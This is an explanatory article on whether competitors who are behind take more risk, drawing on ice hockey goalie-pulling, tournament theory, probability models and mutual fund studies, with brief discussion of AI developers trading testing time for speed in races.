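# Do trailing competitors take more risk? Evidence from tournaments, distressed firms and AI developers

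## What is risk-shifting by a competitor who is behind?

Risk-shifting is a move to a riskier course by someone who will keep the gains if it succeeds and escape part of the losses if it fails. A competitor who is losing a contest is often in that position. In ice hockey, for example, a team that is a goal down with a minute or two left replaces its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which is known as pulling the goalie. The extra attacker improves the team's chance of an equaliser but leaves its own net empty.

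Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, put numbers on both sides of this bargain from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL). With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. With one goalkeeper off, the team with the extra attacker has a 1.97% chance and its opponent a 4.30% chance. The trailing team therefore triples its own chance of scoring and multiplies its opponent's by more than six. (The paper's text still has the team not quite doubling its own chance and nearly quadrupling its opponent's. Those ratios fit the 1.18% and 2.58% of an earlier draft, before the statistician Michael Lopez caught a data error.)

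On these figures, pulling the goalie worsens the team's goal difference by about 0.14 goals a minute on average. But teams are ranked by points, with two for a win, one for a defeat in overtime and none for a defeat in normal time. The margin of defeat matters only for a rarely needed tie-breaker on goal difference. An equaliser takes the game to overtime and is worth about 1.5 points on average, while another goal for the opponent only removes the trailing team's remaining chance of a comeback. Opponents do score into the empty net, and such goals rose from 2.4% of the total in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season as coaches took to pulling the goalie earlier, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*.

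### Tournaments, leaders and laggards

Economists call a contest a tournament when rewards depend on rank and not on absolute performance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘choke factor’* (2017) adds that the rewards are usually fixed in advance and concentrated at the top.

The theory began as an explanation of salaries. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) wanted to explain why a vice-president's pay might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though nobody's skill triples in a day. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work for it. In their model, two workers compete for a larger and a smaller prize, and the margin of victory has no effect on pay. The result depends on luck and on how much each worker invests in skill. A footnote specifies that workers cannot choose how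 much the results vary through luck, so the model covers effort but leaves out the hockey coach's decision about how much risk to take. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, credit Bronars with first noting, in 1987, that two rivals who can react partway through a tournament have opposite reasons to change their risk.

A winner-take-all contest is a tournament in which the first-placed competitor gets all or nearly all of the reward. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the winner receives 1 and everybody else receives 0, however close they came. Few real contests leave the losers with nothing. A fund manager who finishes mid-table, for example, still earns a fee on the money under management. A consolation prize is whatever a competitor receives after losing, and a gamble is less appealing if a bad result could forfeit this prize too.

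The leader is the competitor who is ahead when the choice is made, and a laggard is one who is behind. Interim rank is a competitor's position partway through, such as a fund's place in the table at the end of June or a weightlifter's place between lifts. The labels are obvious with two competitors, but with several hundred they depend on where a researcher draws the line. Chen and colleagues treat only the first-place fund as the leader in their theory, so the fund ranked second of three hundred is a laggard, but in their data they treat the top fifth as leaders. A statement about "laggards" may therefore concern a close runner-up or a hopeless case, and the two may not behave alike.

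Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Its square root is the standard deviation, which people in finance call volatility when they apply it to investment returns. In the hockey example above, pulling the goalie multiplies the variance of the goal difference over ten seconds nearly fivefold and a little more than doubles its standard deviation. It also worsens the average, but that is a separate effect. A fund manager can often add variance while hardly lowering the average, for instance by holding futures, which are agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.

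A payoff is convex when it rises faster for gains than it falls for losses. Suppose that a fund would attract £30 million of new money if it beat its rivals by five percentage points, and would lose £10 million if it fell short by five. A manager who stakes the five points on a fair coin flip gains £10 million on average, while one who stays level with rivals gains nothing. The bet doesn't raise the fund's expected return, so the extra money comes entirely from the shape of the payoff. The hockey standings give a convex payoff to a team that is a goal behind. The opposite is true for a team that is a goal ahead, which earns no more points for winning by two and loses some if it concedes.

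### Three behaviours that share a name

Writers on competition use "taking more risk" for at least three kinds of conduct, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A competitor who shifts risk, like the hockey coach, accepts a wider spread of results, perhaps with a worse average, because only an unusually good result will change their rank. A team that is already losing cannot do worse than lose, and its failure harms nobody outside the contest. An article for the World Economic Forum (2017) gives two business examples: a drug company that turns to more speculative projects after falling behind in a patent race, and a money manager with poor returns who buys riskier assets.

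In the safety-for-speed trade, by contrast, a company shortens its testing or leaves out a safeguard to develop or release a product sooner. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simple version of this trade. In every round a participant chooses Safe development, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps but raises their own risk of a setback. A participant who is two steps behind a rival playing Safe draws level after four rounds of Unsafe if no setback comes first. Unsafe brings certain extra progress and a chance of harm, whereas the hockey coach accepts a known disadvantage for progress that may never come. A participant who is behind may choose Unsafe only to go faster, with no interest in variance, and the leader gains the same extra half step from it.

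The third behaviour is taking a bet whose losses fall on creditors or on the public. The standard case is a company close to bankruptcy. If a bold investment succeeds, the owners collect the profit, but if it fails, lenders absorb much of the loss because the law limits what owners must pay. Economists call it gambling for resurrection when a firm, a bank or an office-holder takes a bad bet because only a lucky win can save them. A company deep in debt has an incentive to take such bets even if it has no rivals, while one that is last in its industry may lack that incentive if it has no debt. In corporate finance, "risk-shifting" usually means only this third behaviour, which is one source of the confusion.

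A single decision can trade safety for speed, make the outcome more variable and create a shared hazard. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day, halves its testing period to release a model before a rival does. The company gains time, but it also widens the range of possible results, from a commercial success to a damaging failure. If some of the harm from a failure could fall on users or on every company in the field, the developer has also created a shared hazard. An observer who sees the shorter testing period has evidence that the company traded safety for speed, but still has to find out whether it wanted a more variable outcome and who would have borne the loss.

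The main bodies of evidence divide as follows.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | How much a fund's returns swing before and after mid-year | A more variable course |
| Sport | Choices with a known difficulty or chance of failure | A more variable course |
| Patent races | Research with predictable results against research with widely spread results | A more variable course |
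| Firms near bankruptcy | Risky investment while lenders stand to lose | Losses passed to others, usually through a more variable course |
| AI race models and experiments | A slower, safer step against a faster, less safe one | Speed bought with safety |
| AI companies' conduct | Testing, safeguards and release dates | Speed bought with safety, sometimes with losses passed to others |

Risk-taking is easier to measure in some settings than in others. Weightlifters must announce a weight before they attempt it, and a heavier weight means a greater chance of failure. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, could therefore record the risk an athlete chose separately from how well the athlete performed. Fund researchers have to infer risk choices from results. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, did this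 for 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991, using changes in volatility late in the year. In research and development the choice is even harder to see, because an outsider who learns that a project failed cannot easily tell whether the plan was bold or just poor. The theory is clearer than the data here. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models a race whose players choose directly between low-variance and high-variance technologies.

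None of the studies of funds, sport or patents measures whether competitors give up safety. Evidence that every trailing fund manager gambled would make it more plausible that rank also affects AI companies' decisions. It would not show that a trailing company cuts its testing, because cutting tests has different downsides and harms different people.

### Two predictions and the gap between them

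The claim about trailing competitors predicts that laggards take more risk than they would if they were level with their rivals, and that leaders take less. Both predictions follow from the same reward, because a large swing in results could help a laggard catch up but could also make a leader fall behind.

It is easy to test whether laggards' risk rises relative to leaders', but hard to test which group changed. Suppose two groups of funds each have a volatility of 15% in the first half of the year, and in the second half the laggards' volatility is two points higher than the leaders'. The laggards may have risen to 17% while the leaders stayed at 15%, or stayed at 15% while the leaders fell to 13%. Both groups might also have risen in a nervous market, to 18% and 16%, or fallen in a calm one, to 14% and 12%. The gap is the same in all four cases, but only in the first did the laggards alone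 raise their risk, as in the popular version of the claim.

Research on mutual funds has had this problem from the start. Brown and colleagues hypothesized only that managers heading for a poor finish would handle risk differently from managers heading for a good one. To test this, they divided each fund's variance later in the year by its variance earlier in the year and compared the ratios of low-ranked and high-ranked funds. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2011), in an earlier version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, objected that this reasoning assumed winning funds would not change their risk, when a leader who expects others to try to catch up has good reason to react.

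There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that laggards are the ones who change how much risk they take. If extra variance does not worsen the expected result, a manager may want as much of it as possible from the first day, and a manager already at the limit cannot add more after falling behind. The first prediction then fails, even though laggards do take more risk than a leader who has turned cautious. If a gamble does worsen the expected result, it makes sense to hold it back until late in the tournament and take it only if the position calls for it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a golfer who tries to reach the green of a long hole in two strokes, which makes a dropped shot much more likely. Pulling the goalie is the same kind of gamble, and cutting safety work probably is too, if a developer expects failures to be expensive.

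Researchers need a baseline to separate the predictions. They can compare each competitor with its own earlier behaviour, but they then have to allow for whatever affected the whole field at the same time. In their 2024 version, Chen and colleagues do this by measuring the top and bottom groups against funds in the middle of the ranking. They also test whether the leaders furthest ahead cut risk the most, as they should if they are protecting their position. However, funds in the middle may be reacting to their rank as well. Funds at both extremes also tend to have got there partly by taking large risks earlier in the year, so a return to normal volatility can look like a decision to be careful.

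The two accounts are easier to tell apart in a laboratory experiment, where researchers can record what the same person does when ahead, level and behind. Real AI companies don't allow such a clean comparison, but the accounts still predict different behavior when the gap between the first and second developers grows. If laggards respond to their position, the second developer becomes more willing to take risks. If only leaders respond, the first becomes more careful and the second doesn't change. Evidence that trailing developers take more risk than leading ones would fit either account.

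## Why does being behind make a gamble worth taking?

A simple probability model gives the basic answer. Two competitors each finish with a score, the higher score wins, and the margin doesn't affect the reward. In the model, the laggard's final score minus the leader's follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of −g and a standard deviation of σ. The gap, g, is the number of points by which the laggard can expect to lose, and σ is the spread that luck creates around that expectation. The laggard wins if the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(−g/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x.

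A competitor that trails by 10 points can raise its chance of winning by taking more risk, even if its average result stays the same. If the standard deviation of its luck (σ) is 5 points, it needs two standard deviations of good luck to win, which happens 2.3% of the time. If σ is 20, it needs only half a standard deviation and wins 30.9% of the time.

Most real gambles also worsen the average result. Suppose that raising σ from 5 to 20 lowers the laggard's expected score by 5 points, so it expects to lose by 15 instead of 10. It still wins 22.7% of the time, about ten times as often as if it had played safe. It could give up as much as 30 points before the gamble stopped being worthwhile, because a gap of 40 with a σ of 20 is two standard deviations, the same as a gap of 10 with a σ of 5. In general, the most it should give up is the gap multiplied by the proportional increase in σ. Here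 σ rises by 300%, so the limit is three times the gap. A laggard only 1 point behind should therefore give up no more than 3 points for the same increase in σ.

The leader's chances move the opposite way, from 97.7% down to 69.1% as σ rises from 5 to 20. It would give up 7.5 points of its lead to get σ back to 5. But the leader controls only part of σ. If the two competitors' luck is independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their separate variances, so the leader can steady its own results but can't remove the variance that the laggard adds. (It is better placed if it can copy the laggard's gamble, since the same luck then affects both.)

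Increasing σ alone raises the laggard's chance of winning towards 50%, but never above it. The size of the benefit depends on the gap. Raising σ from 5 to 20 increases the chance from 42.1% to 48.0% for a laggard who is 1 point behind, and from almost nothing to 2.3% for one who is 40 points behind. The increase is largest, at about 29 percentage points, when the gap is between 8 and 9 points. A competitor who is moderately behind therefore has the most to gain, although a hopeless one will accept the worst odds.

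The result relies on four conditions: rewards depend only on rank, the trailing competitor knows how far behind it is, little time is left, and adding variance requires little sacrifice. Few real contests meet all four.

### When losing badly costs more than losing

A consolation prize discourages a laggard from gambling only if a bad result could forfeit it. A payment that the loser receives after any defeat doesn't change the laggard's choice, however generous it is. Suppose the winner receives 100, and the loser receives a smaller prize for finishing within 30 points of the winner and nothing otherwise. In the example above, a laggard who plays safe almost never falls that far behind, while one who gambles without lowering its average score does so 15.9% of the time. Gambling is still the better choice unless the consolation prize is worth more than 64. If gambling lowers the average score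 by 5 points, that threshold drops to 47.

A penalty works in much the same way. If the loser gets no consolation prize and must pay a fine for finishing more than 30 points behind, the gamble that lowers the expected score by 5 points is no longer worth taking once the fine reaches about 90, nearly as much as the winner's prize. A smaller fine would be enough if the gamble lowered the expected score by more or made such a heavy defeat more likely.

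The worst-performing fund managers may lose their jobs, but research has mostly concentrated on the rewards at the top, according to *Tournament incentives and the risk-taking behavior of financial agents*, a University of Gothenburg project description. Chen and colleagues leave dismissal out of their model, in which trailing funds always take as much risk as they can. That prediction applies to contests in which last place is no worse than second.

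### Time left and the price of a gamble

A laggard with plenty of time can wait for ordinary luck. Suppose a contest has several rounds, σ is 5 in each round of normal play, and gambling raises it to 20 but lowers the laggard's expected score by 5 points a round. With one round left and a gap of 10, gambling raises the laggard's chance of winning from 2.3% to 22.7%. With sixteen rounds left, normal play gives it a 30.9% chance, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches 20 without any gambling. Gambling in all sixteen rounds would lower its expected score by 80 points and its chance of winning to 13.0%. The laggard does better to play normally at first and gamble near the end if it is still behind, like the golfer whom Chen and colleagues describe.

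If the gamble carried no penalty, the laggard would win 45.0% of the time by gambling in every round and would have no reason to wait. Competitors who start level may also gamble immediately. In Chen and colleagues' model of three equally able funds, where added variance carries no penalty, each fund takes the maximum risk from the start to build a lead. In one of their simulations, a fund that took no risk early on won less than 30% of the time against two rivals that each took a standard amount, while a fund that took twice the standard amount won more than 40%. Patent races need separate models because rivals can change course repeatedly over several years.

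### When the leader faces several rivals

A leader who wants to win should always avoid risk if there is only one rival and that rival can take only limited risk. Chen and colleagues show that this is no longer true with two or more rivals, because the leader then has to beat the best of several gambles, and one of them is likely to turn out well.

Suppose two laggards are level, and each gambles with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the other. A leader who is 2 points ahead and takes no risk wins 29.1% of the time, which is less than a one-in-three chance. If the leader gambles as heavily as the laggards, it wins 36.2% of the time. With a 20-point lead, the leader should play safe, since it then wins 70.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% if it gambles. Against ten such laggards, however, a leader with the same 20-point lead should gamble, since it then wins 32.3% of the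 time, compared with 17.8% if it plays safe.

The size of a safe lead depends on the number of rivals, the time left and the most risk they can take. Chen and colleagues find that no lead is safe if risk is unlimited. With three competitors, all take unlimited risk and each wins a third of the time, while a leader who refused to do so would win only a quarter of the time. They derive these results for normally distributed luck, but report the same behaviour when each gamble has only two possible outcomes.

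The laggards' gambles must also be reasonably independent. If every laggard in the example makes the same gamble, they all succeed or fail together, so the leader in effect has one rival and can play safe. When the gambles differ and the lead is small, the theory predicts that the leader and the laggards will take the same amount of risk. A study of a crowded contest could therefore find no difference in risk-taking between them even if all were responding to their rank.

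### When competitors also choose how hard to work

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament theory, workers choose their effort but not their risk. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let them choose both and found that an ordinary tournament then produces high risk and low effort. His two competitors are equally able, so each wins half the time however much luck is involved, and neither needs to gamble to catch up. They take risks because luck makes effort less useful. When luck plays a small part, a little extra work can decide the contest, so both work hard and still win only half the time. Taking more risk lets both work less without changing their chances of winning.

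Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, give a formula for this effect and extend it to competitors who differ in ability. The competitors first choose their risks, then see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. Let W be the difference between the winner's and the loser's prize, and let an effort of e cost ce²/2, where c sets how expensive effort is. In equilibrium, meaning that neither competitor could do better by changing course alone, both choose

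e = (W/c) × (1/σ) × φ(g/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Both make the same effort, so the gap between them does not change. The stronger competitor is the favourite and the weaker one the underdog, and Kräkel and Sliwka note that the difference in ability can also stand for a lead. The table below applies their formula to a prize of 100 for the winner and nothing for the loser, with c equal to 1. The net reward is the expected prize minus the cost of effort.

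| Gap | σ | Effort by each | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Leader's net reward | Laggard's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.8 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 27.3 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 67.6 | 29.3 |

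The top two rows, where the gap is zero, show Hvide's result. More variance cuts effort by three quarters and raises each competitor's net reward from 18.2 to 48.0, while whoever pays the prize gets much less work for the same money. *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) compares this outcome to implicit collusion, since both competitors benefit from working less without having to agree to do so.

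Hvide's remedy is to give the prize to the competitor with the most moderate result instead of the highest. Suppose an employer gives the prize to whoever comes closest to a demanding sales target. A salesperson who takes a wild gamble will probably land far above or far below the target and lose either way, so steady hard work becomes the better strategy. Hvide suggests in a 2000 working paper that this may help explain workplace norms that seem to favour mediocrity. The remedy requires an organiser who sets the rules and can do without exceptional results. It would not suit a race to make a discovery, because the purpose of such a race is to produce an exceptional result.

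Hvide's result also depends on how a gamble spreads the outcomes. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compare a distribution of luck concentrated near zero with one concentrated at the extremes. The second has three times the variance, yet both lead to the same effort in a winner-take-all contest between two or three equal competitors. With four or more, the second leads to higher effort. They show that a change in the distribution of luck is certain to reduce effort, whatever the prizes and the number of competitors, only if it leaves every pair of points in the distribution at least as far apart as before. Widening a bell curve does this, but many real gambles may not.

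Kräkel and Sliwka separate two effects of extra variance when one competitor is ahead. The likelihood effect is the change in each competitor's chance of winning, which always favours the laggard in their model. The effort effect is the change in how hard both competitors work, and it can outweigh the likelihood effect when the gap is small. In the table, a leader who is 1 point ahead loses about 6 percentage points of its chance of winning when σ rises to 20, but it saves so much effort that it is better off. The leader then wants the gamble as much as the laggard does, and both want it mainly because it reduces their effort.

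The effort effect reverses when the gap is large. With a gap of 10 and a σ of 5, the contest is nearly settled and neither competitor has much reason to try. More variance gives the underdog a real chance, so both work harder. Kräkel and Sliwka conclude that even an underdog may prefer low risk, to avoid the extra work, if the prize is large enough relative to the cost of effort. That exception seems unlikely to apply in this example, because the prize would have to be nearly thirty times larger. At that size the formula no longer describes an equilibrium, since the underdog could do better by choosing a different level of effort.

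Kräkel's own paper gives another reason an underdog might be cautious. If the competitors value the prize differently, the one who values it more works harder, and extra variance can widen the difference in effort between them. The underdog then gains from luck but loses from the favourite's greater effort, so its chance of winning may fall overall. Kräkel calls this a reversed likelihood effect in the version published in 2008. The effect occurs only if risk is limited. If risk is unlimited, the underdog can always turn the contest into a coin toss, and Kräkel finds that it never does better by choosing anything else.

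Laboratory results support the likelihood effect more strongly than the predictions about effort. In *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008) had one player choose the level of risk before both players chose high or low effort. Underdogs in this game have no theoretical reason to choose low risk, so the study focused on favourites. Favourites reliably chose low risk when risk would change only their chance of winning. The evidence was weaker in the treatments where theory predicted that favourites would choose high risk, either to reduce both players' effort or to discourage the underdog from trying.

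Kräkel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nieken with equal players, which comes closer to testing Hvide's model. Participants worked less when risk was higher, as Hvide predicted, but only about half chose the high risk, although under his model all of them should have. Neither experiment tested whether underdogs gamble, because the players who chose the risk were equals in Nieken's experiment and favourites in the other.

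### When the laggard misjudges the gap

A competitor who is unsure how far behind it is has less reason to gamble. Suppose a firm whose rival works in secret believes it is around 10 points behind, with a standard deviation of 20 on that estimate. This uncertainty has the same effect on the calculation as luck does. The firm estimates that it wins 31.4% of the time if it plays safe and 36.2% if it raises σ from 5 to 20. The largest drop in average score it should accept for the extra variance falls from 30 points to just under 4. The firm might already be ahead, in which case a gamble would put its lead at risk.

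Overconfidence can remove the reason to gamble. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, model two equally able competitors who each overestimate their own ability. Each sees the rival's ability correctly, so both believe they are the favourite. If the bias is small, they choose high risk and low effort, as in Hvide's model, but if it is large, each chooses low risk to protect an imaginary lead. In one numerical example, they switch to low risk when each overestimates its result by about 0.95 points, roughly half the standard deviation of the low-risk option. Competitors with a bias of 1 point then choose an effort of 1.38, against 0.75 for rational ones, because effort has more effect on who wins when there is less luck involved. A very large bias makes them complacent, and their effort falls below the rational level again.

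When Jacober and Santos-Pinto give one competitor more ability than the other, a moderately confident underdog that still recognises that it is weaker takes the high risk, while the favourite plays safe. If the underdog's overconfidence is larger than the real gap, it believes it is ahead and may choose low risk too. When they match an overconfident competitor with a rational one of the same ability, the overconfident one may take less risk than its rival, but never more. These results concern people who overestimate their own ability. Someone who underestimates how risky a project is could make the opposite mistake and gamble without meaning to.

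## Do fund managers who trail at mid-year take more risk?

A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors, and a management company invests them for a fee. The fee is typically between 0.25% and 0.60% of the fund's assets, according to *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article by Keith Brown and Laura Starks in strategy+business. The company therefore earns more by attracting more money, and investors choose funds mainly on past returns. Successful funds take in most of the new money, while the assets of unsuccessful ones stay about the same. This competition for money has a finishing date because the media publish many of the popular rankings around the end of December (Basak and Makarov, 2010, *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*).

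Managers' own pay often has a similar shape. In Brown and Starks's example, a manager receives a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of comparable funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing for the bottom half. Someone heading for the bottom half in July has little to lose from a gamble, unless the losses are bad enough to get them fired.

Investors don't abandon poor funds as eagerly as they chase good ones. *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns* explains this by treating a bad year as a weaker guide to the future than a good one, because companies tend to drop strategies that fail. However, Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that this reluctance to leave is concentrated in funds that have done badly two years running. Investors respond much more strongly to a first bad year, so a manager having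 one may have more to lose than the tournament account assumes.

### The 1996 test

Brown and colleagues treated each calendar year as a separate tournament. They compounded each fund's monthly returns from January to a cut-off month, M, and called the funds above the median winners and those below it losers. They then calculated each fund's risk adjustment ratio, which is the standard deviation of its monthly returns after month M divided by the standard deviation up to month M. A ratio of 1.2 means that the fund's returns were 20% more volatile in the later part of the year. Finally, they placed the funds in a two-by-two table by whether they were winners or losers and whether their ratios were above or below the median. If rank has no effect on risk, each of the four cells should contain about 25% of the funds. The tournament hypothesis predicts that losers with high ratios and winners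 with low ratios will each make up more than 25%.

*Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Melton, Zorn and DeFusco), which later applied the method to other funds, lists the variations. The cut-off month ranged from April to August, and each test was repeated without December, when managers may tidy up their portfolios before investors see them.

In the 1996 paper, mid-year losers increased their volatility by more than mid-year winners did. The result was strongest with July as the cut-off, which makes sense if managers change course after seeing the second-quarter rankings. The tests cover the twelve tournaments from 1980 to 1991, according to Brown and Starks in *strategy+business* and Jans and Otten (2005) in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, although the paper's abstract gives the period as 1976 to 1991.

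The table counts funds and doesn't measure how much risk each one added, so a statistically significant result can reflect a small effect. With 1,000 observations, the result would pass the usual 5% test if each of the two predicted cells held 266 funds instead of 250. In that case, 53% of losers would have an above-median ratio, compared with 47% of winners.

Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how new money responded to performance in growth funds and growth-and-income funds between 1982 and 1992. They used that relationship to work out when a manager would gain from taking more risk and when from taking less. They then compared the shares each fund held in September with those it held in December, and found that managers had changed their risk in the directions the relationship implied. Changes in holdings are better evidence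 of a decision than changes in volatility, because they show what the managers owned. The finding supports the claim that managers respond to incentives, which depend on a fund's exact return so far, but it doesn't show that every manager below the median takes more risk.

### How risk can appear to change when managers do nothing

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, made the same kind of comparison as the 1996 study but used daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. His sample covered 230 US equity funds from 1985 to 1995, so it overlapped with the later years of the original study.

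Daily returns measure volatility far more precisely than monthly returns do. If the year is split after July, the standard deviation for the later period is based on only five monthly returns and is typically off by about a third. Those five months contain about 105 trading days, so using daily returns cuts the typical error to about 7%. But imprecision alone would be more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. Busse attributed the false effect to autocorrelation, meaning that a fund's return on one day is related to its return on the day before.

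Suppose a fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and a month has 21 trading days. If the days are independent, good and bad days partly cancel out, and the monthly standard deviation is 4.6%. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.1, good days tend to follow good days, and the monthly figure rises to 5.0%. A fund whose autocorrelation went from zero to 0.1 at mid-year would show a risk adjustment ratio of 1.09 without any change in its daily risk. If this happened to losers more than to winners, a researcher using monthly data would find what looks like tournament behaviour, with losers raising their risk more than winners.

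Busse's explanation is itself disputed. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, as reported by Jans and Otten, concluded that autocorrelation distorts tests on daily data more than tests on monthly data. They also pointed out that the original test treats funds as independent, although funds with the same style often rise and fall together. A few hundred growth funds may therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

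Schwarz identified another problem in 2012, known as sorting bias. Ranking funds by their returns also partly ranks them by the risk they have just taken, and unusually high or low volatility tends to return to normal. Suppose that all funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of the year some happen to have 18% and others 12%. If the market rises, the more volatile funds will tend to be the winners. When all funds return to 15% in the second half, the ratio of second-half to first-half volatility is 0.83 for the winners and 1.25 for the losers, even though no manager has reacted to their ranking. In a falling market, the more volatile funds are mostly losers, so the pattern reverses.

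A master's thesis, *Are There Tournaments In Mutual Funds?*, found this link with rising and falling markets. It also found that autocorrelation made no difference to its results, which counts against Busse's explanation but not his conclusion. A student thesis is not strong evidence, but the arithmetic of sorting bias doesn't depend on it.

### What the managers bought and sold

Trailing managers can also appear to take more risk because volatility tends to rise after shares fall. A fund that has had a bad first half will probably become more volatile even if its manager makes no trades. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, separated this effect from managers' trades for 5,565 actively managed US equity funds between 1991 and 2010. They calculated how volatile each fund would have been if it had kept the portfolio it held the previous December. The difference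 between that figure and the fund's actual volatility, which they call the volatility gap, reflects the manager's trades.

Changes in the volatility of the unchanged portfolios accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in funds' volatility changes. A fund's rank at mid-year did not explain changes in the volatility gap over the whole period or in either decade. Karoui and Meier did find that trades made before the end of June had a small effect in the direction of the tournament hypothesis.

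They also ran the conventional test on total volatility. Moving up one-tenth of the ranking went with a fall of 0.06 percentage points in the monthly standard deviation, which they regard as economically insignificant. From the bottom of the table to the top, this adds up to 0.6 points a month, or about 2 points annualised, which is not obviously trivial. But the same test gave a similar result for 570 index funds, whose managers just track a list of shares. The relationship was even stronger for individual shares, which have no manager, so the result reflected something about share prices.

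Karoui and Meier acknowledge that a manager may notice that a portfolio has become riskier and decide to leave it alone. Their method would count that as no action, even if the manager would have cut the risk had the fund been ahead.

### Leaders and trailers against the middle

Chen and colleagues went back to daily returns, using funds from 1999 to 2022, and compared funds at the top and bottom of the mid-year ranking with those in the middle. Leading funds cut their annualised volatility by 0.421 percentage points relative to the middle group, as the theory predicted. Trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.337 points.

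Those two cuts differ by 0.084 points. A researcher who compared only leaders with trailers would find that trailers had become slightly riskier relative to leaders, just as in 1996, even though both groups had become more cautious than the middle.

The average cut of 0.421 points is small, less than 3% of the risk of a fund with a volatility of 15%. But leaders with larger leads cut more. A fund 10% ahead of the one at the 80th percentile reduced its volatility by 6.31%. The cuts were also larger when Chen and colleagues measured the ranking later in the year, when rivals had less time to catch up. Sorting bias may account for some of this, and for the fall in volatility at both ends of the ranking, although Chen and colleagues suggest that trailing managers cut risk because they feared losing their jobs.

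### The threat of dismissal

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1998) found that the way companies dismiss managers gives younger ones a reason to avoid risk. A fund's recent performance affects whether its manager leaves, and this effect is stronger for younger managers, perhaps because their employers are still finding out how good they are. Younger managers also made fewer bets of their own and stayed closer to what other funds were doing. A manager who holds the same shares as everyone else is harder to single out for blame after a bad year.

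Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele tested in 2009 whether fear of losing their jobs affects how managers respond to a poor first half. They estimated the risk managers intended to take from the shares each fund held at mid-year and the volatility of those shares in the first half. This kept unexpected market moves after June from being mistaken for managers' decisions. As Karoui and Meier describe the results, managers of poorly performing funds raised their risk relative to managers of well-performing ones when the risk of unemployment was low. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, add that market conditions affected both whether managers raised or lowered their risk and by how much.

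The threat of dismissal discourages risk-taking, like the penalty for a heavy defeat in the previous section. A fund company may keep most of its investors after a bad gamble, but the manager may lose their job. Trailing managers may therefore take more risk when the job market is good and less when it is bad, so the average effect across all years can be near zero even if managers respond strongly in both conditions.

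The fear of dismissal probably stops restraining managers once dismissal looks almost certain, because caution is then unlikely to save their jobs. Lee and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Khorana in which managers increased their risk before their companies replaced them, and find a similar pattern among funds with extremely poor returns. This behavior is closer to gambling for resurrection than to an ordinary attempt to move up the rankings, and it concerns only a small part of the industry.

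### Models in which the leader takes more risk

Two theoretical papers predict the opposite of the 1996 hypothesis. In Taylor's 2003 model, two managers each choose between a risky asset and a safe one. According to Hallahan and Faff's *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*, the model predicts that a losing manager gambles when competing against a fixed benchmark, but that the winning manager is more likely to gamble when the rival can react. Each manager chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, so that the other can't predict the choice.

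Suppose, for example, that the leader is 5 points ahead and each manager must hold either cash or shares for the rest of the year. Shares return 3 points more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If both managers make the same choice, the gap stays at 5 points and the leader wins. The laggard can win only by choosing differently and beating the leader by more than 5 points over the rest of the year. The probability of this is 44.7% if the laggard holds shares and the leader holds cash, and 29.7% if the laggard holds cash and the leader holds shares.

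The leader wants to hold the same asset as the laggard, who wants to hold a different one. Since shares usually beat cash, the laggard is a bigger threat when holding shares than when holding cash, so the leader holds shares more often. In equilibrium, the leader holds shares 60% of the time and the laggard 40%. The laggard's overall chance of winning is 17.8%. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader cannot copy a rival's bet.

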